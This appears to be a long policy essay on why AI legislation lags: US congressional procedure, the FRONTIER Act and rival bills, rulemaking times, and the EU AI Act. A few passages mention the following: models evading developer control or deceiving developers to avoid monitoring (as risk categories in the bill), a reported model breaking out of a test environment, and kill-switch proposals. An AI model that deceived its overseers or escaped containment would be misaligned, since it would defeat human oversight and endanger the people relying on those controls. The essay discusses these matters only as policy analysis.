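Introducing a drafted bill takes minutes. The Speaker of the House then sends it to each committee whose subjects it touches, which for AI can mean commerce, science, the courts and defence. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. The chair has no deadline, and most bills end here without a vote. Even the majority's bills can stall. House Republicans' privacy bill sat in the Energy and Commerce Committee with no timetable in 2026, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

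A bill that clears committee waits for time on the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders set the schedule. They can bring up an uncontroversial bill under a fast procedure, with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but it then needs two thirds of the votes. For other bills, the Rules Committee first sets the terms of debate, and then a simple majority is enough. If the leaders refuse to schedule a bill, 218 members can sign a petition to force a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). For example, the House Science Committee approved a bill in late June to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

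Elections shorten the calendar further. Shutt (2026) noted in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* that both chambers met only briefly in September 2026 before members went home to campaign until mid-November. Bills therefore cannot move for about two months every second year.

Any senator can keep a debate open, and closing it takes 60 of the 100 votes. The majority leader files a motion to end debate, the Senate votes on it two days later, and if it passes, up to 30 more hours of debate follow. Opponents can demand all of this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, so a contested bill can take a week or more even if it has 60 votes. The Senate can skip these steps when no senator objects, and many narrow bills pass this way.

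The other chamber must then pass the same text, but it does not have to consider the bill at all. On 13 January 2026 the Senate passed a bill by Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. In June, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) from the law firm Steptoe still listed the bill as passed only by the Senate.

Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress seldom overrides a veto. It overrode one of the ten vetoes Donald Trump issued in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which contained the National AI Initiative Act. Trump had vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI.

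The TikTok law also illustrates the main shortcut, which is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. It passed as part of a foreign aid package. In November 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted to add tighter limits on chip exports to the next defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. This method works best for short provisions that the leaders of both parties can accept, so a whole regulatory system for frontier developers would be hard to attach to a defence bill.

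### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the broadest of the bipartisan bills on frontier models. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in early June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft also covered the workforce, education and research. It soon had opponents in industry, civil society and the labour movement, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even so, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

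The sponsors then cut the draft down to its rules for frontier developers and introduced the result on 23 July with four colleagues, two from each party: Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. The revision took about seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters credited researchers and advocates with improving the bill. But the bill dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers throughout the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, objects that an employee could still report an incident through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job for it.

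The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by the size of the developer, measured over the previous 36 months. Each tier adds to the duties of the one above it:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
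| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Undergo assessment by an outside body that the Commerce Department has licensed |

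A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a model giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model and a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test loose enough that two competent assessors could easily disagree.

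The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has reduced its support among Democrats and safety advocates.

The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and then the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in early September (*US HB9925*). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had spent August pressing for a markup that month. He also wanted to add rules on containing models because of an incident, within a month of the bill's introduction, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

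Faisal reports that Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline by late November. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The July bill let the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation. Under the outline, developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would face outside evaluations, and the government could order them to correct serious risks. If Faisal's summary is exact, the outline covers fewer companies than the July bill, which set the revenue threshold at $5 billion over three years. The bill has not had a floor vote. Unless it passes in the last weeks of this Congress, it will expire on 3 January, 164 days after its introduction, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

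### Rival plans

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. They had not published the text by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the plan as building on a bill that the two got through committee in the previous Congress. Thune decides what reaches the Senate floor until January, an advantage no other sponsor had. But the plan stalled before reaching the floor, in talks led by Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of those talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

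Two other bipartisan bills give the job to different departments. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration already did some of this informally and that a law would ensure it continued. In the House, a bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act would put its office in the Commerce Department, so the three bills involve three departments, each with its own committees in Congress.

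The strictest proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

Anthropic has written its own AI bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under it, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause overriding some state laws, which it called "not precise enough". A company that publicly asks for regulation and then drafts a bill giving the regulator fewer powers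 gives opponents an easy argument. But Congress is thinly staffed, and lobbyists often supply it with ready-made text.

In September, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives and company records. By November, he was presenting a single committee as a way to speed up technology legislation, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). Whether it would do so depends on the resolution creating it, because a select committee can send bills to the floor only if that resolution authorizes it to. Without that power, the committee would investigate while the existing committees kept control of the legislation.

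Lieu and two colleagues also proposed a 20-member expert commission in June 2023, but the bill died in committee. Congress had created one such commission before, the National Security Commission on AI, in August 2018 and received its final report in March 2021, about two and a half years later. If a new commission took as long, models' time horizons would double more than seven times at today's pace before it finished.

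### After the companies asked for rules

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI called for a slowdown, and several wanted the government involved. Regulated industries rarely do this. If company lobbying had been the main obstacle to a federal law, the next few weeks should have looked different from the months before.

President Trump rejected the idea at once. On Sunday, in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen. On Monday he called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were so worried.

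On Sunday, House Speaker Mike Johnson offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against hasty rules and proposed a summit of company heads and political leaders. By Tuesday he was arguing that fears of human extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies. He also ruled out a moratorium, saying it would give China the lead.

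Johnson had a point about the missing solution, since Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but not on what to do about it. Some backed the Sanders–Casar ban, some wanted federal safety reviews or Gallego's committee, and others supported the FRONTIER Act, which House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited as an example of the party's work. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. She was also not part of the negotiations on the Thune–Klobuchar bill, so a deal on it would not have bound the committee's other Democrats.

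Some members responded to the warnings by pushing for action. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for immediate action (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday, three days after the warnings, several of them told Roll Call.

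By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz called this frustrating and said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. The only measure with a plausible chance before November was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

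Officials had already heard the warning from the people best placed to give it, so this episode is good evidence about decision time rather than recognition. The president's opposition mattered most, because it gave Republican leaders little reason to use scarce floor time on a bill that faced a veto. The industry as a whole did not block the bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the Senate talks and some investors close to Trump saw the warnings as a ploy by the biggest companies to lock in favourable rules.

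### Committee disputes and the midterms

In the last week of November, The New York Times reported that bipartisan efforts to regulate AI were gaining momentum but that slow procedure and turf battles between committees were holding them back. Faisal, writing for the news site Paktechstan, summarises that report but goes further, claiming that the bills are stalling "not over whether to act, but over who gets to lead". This is too strong, because Faisal's article also lists disagreements over mandatory testing and state laws, and the president's resistance, none of which concerns committee jurisdiction. The article also says, without giving a source, that the chair of House Energy and Commerce announced in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance.

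Committee responsibilities do overlap, though, and the FRONTIER Act needed two committees in the House alone. Gallego designed the select committee to get round this problem, and complained that the two chambers' structure "cannot match the speed of it". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, compared the Senate to a glacier. The number of proposals keeps growing. On 19 November Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. A new House caucus of more than two dozen members from both parties is looking for common ground among the proposals.

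Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), whereas Republican leaders had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. Democratic senators were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

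The change of majority removes some of the obstacles. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a markup and a vote. Frank Pallone is the likely chair of House Energy and Commerce, where the FRONTIER Act stalled, and by custom Cantwell would take over Senate Commerce. Both favour stronger oversight than the Republicans they would replace. The change could help or hurt the FRONTIER Act, since Democrats who dislike its override of state laws will have more influence over the text.

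A contested bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Basu predicted in September that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won Congress. After the election, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard could follow. The later assessments were made knowing the result, but Basu's argument rested on the veto, which the election did not change. The most likely route to a law is a narrow bill that Trump has some reason to sign, or a provision in a defence or spending bill that he does not want to block.

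Even if a frontier bill introduced in January 2027 moves as fast as the Take It Down Act did in 2025, the president won't sign it until May. That is ten months after the FRONTIER Act's introduction, and the bill's duties would start later.

### When Congress has been fast

Congress can pass major laws within weeks. Three cases come up often in arguments about AI:

| Law | Trigger | Signed | Days | Final votes |
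|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act (surveillance and police powers) | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 |
| Bank rescue ($700 billion) | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | House 263–171, Senate 74–25 |
| CARES Act (about $2 trillion in pandemic relief) | National emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 | House voice vote, Senate 96–0 |

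By comparison, 76 days after the companies' warnings, on 27 November, no frontier AI bill had reached a floor vote.

The choice of trigger makes Congress look faster than it was, especially in the two economic cases. Doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19 in January 2020, 66 days before the CARES Act. Credit markets had begun to seize up in August 2007, almost fourteen months before the bank rescue. In both cases Congress had warnings and did fairly little, much as it has with AI, until something happened that nobody could ignore.

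The bank rescue is the most instructive of the three, because Congress nearly refused it. The House voted it down on 29 September 2008, by 228 to 205. The American stock market fell about 7% that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Members could see the effect of their vote the same day. Postponing an AI bill in committee has no such immediate, visible effect. In July 2026 Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, which was a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, but no constituent had lost money. The September warnings concerned harm that had not happened yet, which is why Trump could call them a hoax and Johnson could call them overstated.

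Congress also had remedies ready when it passed the crisis laws. The Justice Department had wanted many of the Patriot Act's powers before the attacks. Treasury officials had drafted a bank rescue plan in April 2008, five months before they needed it. The idea of sending people money already existed in 2020. For frontier AI, Congress has a choice between annual audits, government testing, kill switches and a ban, which rest on incompatible views of what the danger is. Having so many competing bills makes agreement harder, but the drafts could save time later. If a disaster happened tomorrow, members would probably use an existing draft, which at the moment would be the FRONTIER Act or something like it.

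The president supported each law. George W. Bush asked for the first two, and Trump backed the third. The 2008 case also undermines two common excuses for delay in 2026, divided government and a coming election. Democrats controlled both houses under a Republican president, as they will from January, and the final vote came 32 days before an election.

Congress passed the Patriot Act so quickly that many members who voted for it had almost no time to read it. Congress had set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The bank rescue went better, partly because its text was so broad. Congress had approved the money mainly to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would put capital directly into banks. An AI law that Congress wrote in two weeks would probably also give the executive branch broad powers and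 contain few details. People who want strict limits on frontier developers and people who fear government control of AI both have reasons to prefer a slower bill.

### One law that passed and one that stalled

The Take It Down Act shows that Congress can also legislate on AI without a national emergency. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Its sponsors were Senators Cruz and Klobuchar, whose safety talks failed in September 2026. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

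The bill had most of what the crisis laws had, on a smaller scale. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nudes of them told Congress about it in person. The remedy was familiar because platforms already removed copyrighted material on request. The first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the bill. It also imposed no requirements on frontier developers. Opponents who worried that false requests would lead platforms to delete lawful speech had few allies in either party.

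Popular bills can still fail. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022 to make platforms take reasonable steps against harms to children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders, some of whom worried about free speech, never brought it to the floor. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. That December, Areas Munhoz and Brody (2025), who cover technology policy for Punchbowl News, were still discussing what it would take for the children's online safety bills to become law.

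The children's bill was in trouble partly because of a separate dispute over state AI laws. In mid-2025 Blackburn withdrew from a compromise on a federal moratorium on those laws, and the moratorium failed. The leaders of the committees involved were openly frustrated, and IAPP's *A view from DC* judged that the children's bill and Blackburn's other priorities had become much less likely to advance that term.

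## From a passed law to an enforceable rule

A new law often doesn't bind anyone as soon as the president signs it. When Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, its criminal ban applied at once, but platforms had a year to set up the 48-hour removal system. That law was short enough for Congress to write the duties out in full. Broader statutes usually leave the details to an agency, and companies have no obligations under those parts until the agency has finished. Implementation time then depends mostly on rulemaking, the process a US agency uses to turn a statute's general commands into detailed binding rules.

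### The steps of a rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic sequence, and later statutes and executive orders have added to it. A large rule normally goes through these steps:

1. The agency decides that it needs a rule, gathers data and drafts a proposal, with an estimate of costs and benefits.
2. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft, generally within 90 days, and collects objections from other departments.
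3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments.
4. The agency answers the comments, revises the text and sends it back to OIRA.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days if the rule is a major one.
6. Opponents sue, and a court can suspend the rule or strike it down.

White House review can change what a rule requires. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 12 rules that had gone through this review, and 10 had changed. In one, the Food and Drug Administration wanted dietary supplement makers to keep reserve samples for three years, and the review cut that to two.

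### How long rules take

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) timed 16 rules from four agencies, from the agency's decision to start until the final text. The average was just over four years:

| Agency | Average | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.3 years | 8 months (online shareholder forums) | 1.8 years (proxy materials on the internet) |
| Department of Transportation | 3.3 years | 1.9 years (human space flight) | 5.1 years (air tour safety) |
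| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.5 years | 4.2 years (ethylene oxide emissions) | 6.4 years (two drinking-water rules) |
| Food and Drug Administration | 7.0 years | 11 months (ozone-depleting substances) | 13.9 years (drug labels for physicians) |

Sixteen rules are not a representative sample, and the start dates are the agencies' best guesses. Staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally begins. The securities regulator also had an advantage, because independent agencies did not then have to send their drafts to OIRA. An executive order of February 2025 ended that exemption.

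Other counts give quite different answers. The consumer group Public Citizen measured from when a rule first appeared in the government's published agenda and found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average had risen to 3.4 years for rules completed in 2015, the longest in data going back to 1996, according to Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016). The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes that slowness is a general problem. It found a median of 13 months, with the long delays concentrated in a few agencies. The workplace safety agency finished only four rules in the period Cato studied, and they took a decade on average.

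These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few very slow rules can raise an average while barely affecting a median, and Cato's median includes some "instantaneous" rules. But which figure is used matters a great deal for AI. If models' time horizons double every four months, they double about three times during a 13-month rulemaking and about thirteen times during one of GAO's average length.

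In most of GAO's cases, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything between the proposal and the final rule. Formal White House review accounted for only 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules in the years Legal Planet checked. It typically lasts about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Legal Planet points out that an agency may also lose time preparing for the review, which nobody has measured. So shortening the comment period or speeding up the formal review would save weeks on a process that takes years.

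GAO also found that management priorities and deadlines mattered, and that a rule's size or complexity did not explain most of the variation. The rule on human space flight, the newest technology in the sample, took under two years. A frontier AI rule with the president's backing could probably match that. But a change of president can stall rulemaking. When the presidency changed hands on 20 January 2025, "the administrative state stopped in its tracks", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

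Agencies can skip the proposal when they find "good cause", meaning that asking for comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them as final or interim final rules without a proposal, including 55 in response to the pandemic. The public can comment on an interim final rule after publication, and the agency may then amend it. Congress can also direct an agency to skip the proposal, as it did for small-business loans in the CARES Act. A frontier AI statute could contain the same clause, but the agency would then bind companies to a rule before hearing from anyone outside government about its mistakes.

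### Old words and new technology after Loper Bright

Courts will uphold a rule only if the agency had the power to make it. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case involving the oil company, judges faced with an ambiguous statute had to accept the agency's reading if it was "permissible", even if they would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves.

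Loper Bright hurts agencies most when they apply an old statute to something its drafters never imagined. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* lists federal rules on drones, self-driving cars and net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic) as relying on Chevron, openly or tacitly. The net neutrality rules were the first to be struck down. The Federal Communications Commission had to fit broadband into definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, and in January 2025 an appeals court cited Loper Bright, interpreted those definitions itself and rejected the rules. An agency that tried to regulate frontier models under a general consumer or product law would run the same risk.

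A second line of cases makes that risk worse. In a 2022 climate case, the Court held that on questions of great economic or political importance, an agency must show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Brookings' *As technology races forward* criticises the two rulings for weakening expert agencies as technology speeds up.

But the effect on a new AI law could be small. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warn against overstating the decision. The Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or to set "reasonable" limits. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within those limits and gave proper reasons. According to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*, Justice Elena Kagan asked during the arguments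 what would happen if Congress passed a sweeping AI bill with "all kinds of delegations". Kagan, who later dissented, worried that judges would fill gaps that Congress had meant for people who understand AI, though that worry is weaker if the delegations are explicit.

New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* recommends giving an AI agency explicit authority with some flexibility, which is hard to draft. A power that names today's techniques will become outdated when they do, while a very general one leaves room for challengers to dispute its scope. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) expects courts and agencies to struggle with the boundary of delegated authority "for years to come". Nobody has measured how much Loper Bright adds to implementation time. The added time may come mainly before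 a rule is published, as agency lawyers look for firmer support for each clause.

### The cyber reporting law of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the closest American precedent for making frontier developers report incidents. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and communications companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, unrelated to CAISI).

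President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. CISA nearly met the first deadline, publishing a proposal of more than 400 pages in the Federal Register on 4 April 2024. The law firm Venable (2024) reported that CISA expected the final rule to take effect in early 2026.

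CISA missed the rule's statutory deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026 (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). A lapse in its department's funding delayed another round of public meetings until June 2026 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). CISA missed the September target too. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Almost 56 months after the law was signed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

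*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists the fundamental questions still open in October 2026: who must report, which incidents count, what a report must contain and how to avoid duplicating other reporting rules. Congress had set the 72-hour reporting deadline but left most of the rest open. One security executive estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters wanted it narrower.

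That breadth makes CIRCIA a pessimistic guide to AI regulation. A rule for frontier developers might cover a dozen companies, most of which already publish safety frameworks, so the agency would have far fewer objections to answer. But CIRCIA had bipartisan support and firm statutory deadlines, which a frontier bill may lack. CISA faced few consequences for missing those deadlines, since the usual remedy for a late rule is a lawsuit asking a judge to set a new one.

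The delay has also changed what the rule is for. ChatGPT did not exist when Biden signed the law. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's hardest range. At that pace, a similar model could get through four such networks, one after another, before the first victim's report was due. CISA cannot shorten the deadline in the final rule, because the statute forbids it to require reports sooner than 72 hours.

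### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act applies directly in every member country, and much of its detail is in the text that legislators voted on, so it leaves less to agency rulemaking than American laws often do. But its duties start on staggered dates, and companies depend on technical standards and guidance that other bodies write after the law passes.

The table sets the Act's stages beside the models of the time. The time horizons are METR's original 50% estimates.

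| Date | Stage of the law | Frontier models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission publishes its proposal | GPT-3 writes fluent but unreliable paragraphs; horizon about 9 seconds |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT arrives while the member governments and the European Parliament are still preparing their versions | GPT-3.5 writes essays and short programs; about 36 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree to cover general-purpose models | GPT-4 passes many professional exams; about 5 minutes |
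| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixes small faults in software; about 18 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 completes multi-hour programming tasks about half the time; 2 hours 17 minutes |
| July–August 2026 | The first amendment takes effect; the Commission can start to fine developers of general-purpose models | Claude Mythos Preview has taken over simulated company networks; METR has no reliable figures above 16 hours |

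The horizon grew about 900-fold between the proposal and the first duties for general-purpose models. Cyber capability was barely part of the 2021 debate but had become a main worry by the end of that period. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions Mythos's reported ability in April 2026 to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

The legal lag for chatbots is easy to calculate because people noticed ChatGPT immediately, so recognition time was close to zero. The Act was signed about 18 and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and another 25 and a half months passed before the Commission could fine anyone, for a total of 44. Implementation took longer than legislation, even though Europe had to negotiate a new category among 27 governments and a parliament. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025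 into line, by which time most of those models will be obsolete.

### What the 2021 text left out

The Commission's draft sorted AI by purpose. It banned a few uses, put heavier duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and law enforcement, and required some systems, including chatbots, to tell people they were dealing with a machine. It presumed that all other systems were low-risk and, as Emborg explained on Verfassungsblog, imposed no duties on them.

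This works for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what it is for. But a large language model has no single purpose when its developer trains it, and can later be used to rank applicants, write poems or look for security holes. The draft would have placed most duties on the company that turned the model into a high-risk product, even though that company could not inspect the model's training or repair a dangerous capability in it. It would have required very little of the developers who could.

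GPT-3 had already been available to developers for ten months when the Commission published its draft, although people often say that ChatGPT overtook the law. Officials did not yet see that the technology needed its own category. Enforceable duties came more than six years after GPT-3's release. The member governments started drafting provisions on general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but the early versions largely exempted these systems. A faster procedure would have done little about this, and might have passed the 2021 text in 2022 without the most important category.

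### How the Act took in the new category

The slow negotiations turned out to be useful because the text could still be changed when ChatGPT made the omission obvious. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in its June 2023 version. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred self-regulation. France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own. The negotiators still reached a deal in December.

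The final Act sets two layers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a measure that becomes less reliable as training methods change. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Its powers over the high-risk list are narrower than Emborg had hoped, since it can add uses only within the eight areas legislators chose.

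The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or what a good safety framework contains. Those details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the help of about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code can also go further than the Act. CSIS notes that the Act's text does not mandate third-party evaluations, but the code calls for signatories to bring in outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. Experts can rewrite such a provision in months without amending the Act.

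This part of the system worked fairly well. The code was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Developers had little time to read the final version, but they had been involved while the experts wrote it.

For high-risk systems, the same approach failed. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by Europe's standards bodies. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by spring 2025, but they were not ready. Standards committees work by consensus across many industries, while the code's drafters dealt with one subject and a handful of companies. Leaving detail to others makes a statute last longer, but some of the time saved in the legislature is then spent on implementation, and a late standard can hold up a law that is already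 in force.

### Two readings of the 2026 delays

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Parliament and the member governments adopted the AI part in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The AI changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

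There is a solid argument that the amendment was a sensible correction, because without standards companies would have had to guess what the law required and regulators would have had to punish wrong guesses. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also late. They were due in February 2026 but existed only in draft when the amendment came out, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aims as reducing the burden and dealing with "acknowledged implementation challenges". The amendment also tightened some rules. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital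 Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, adds that the amendment rolled back no duty already in force.

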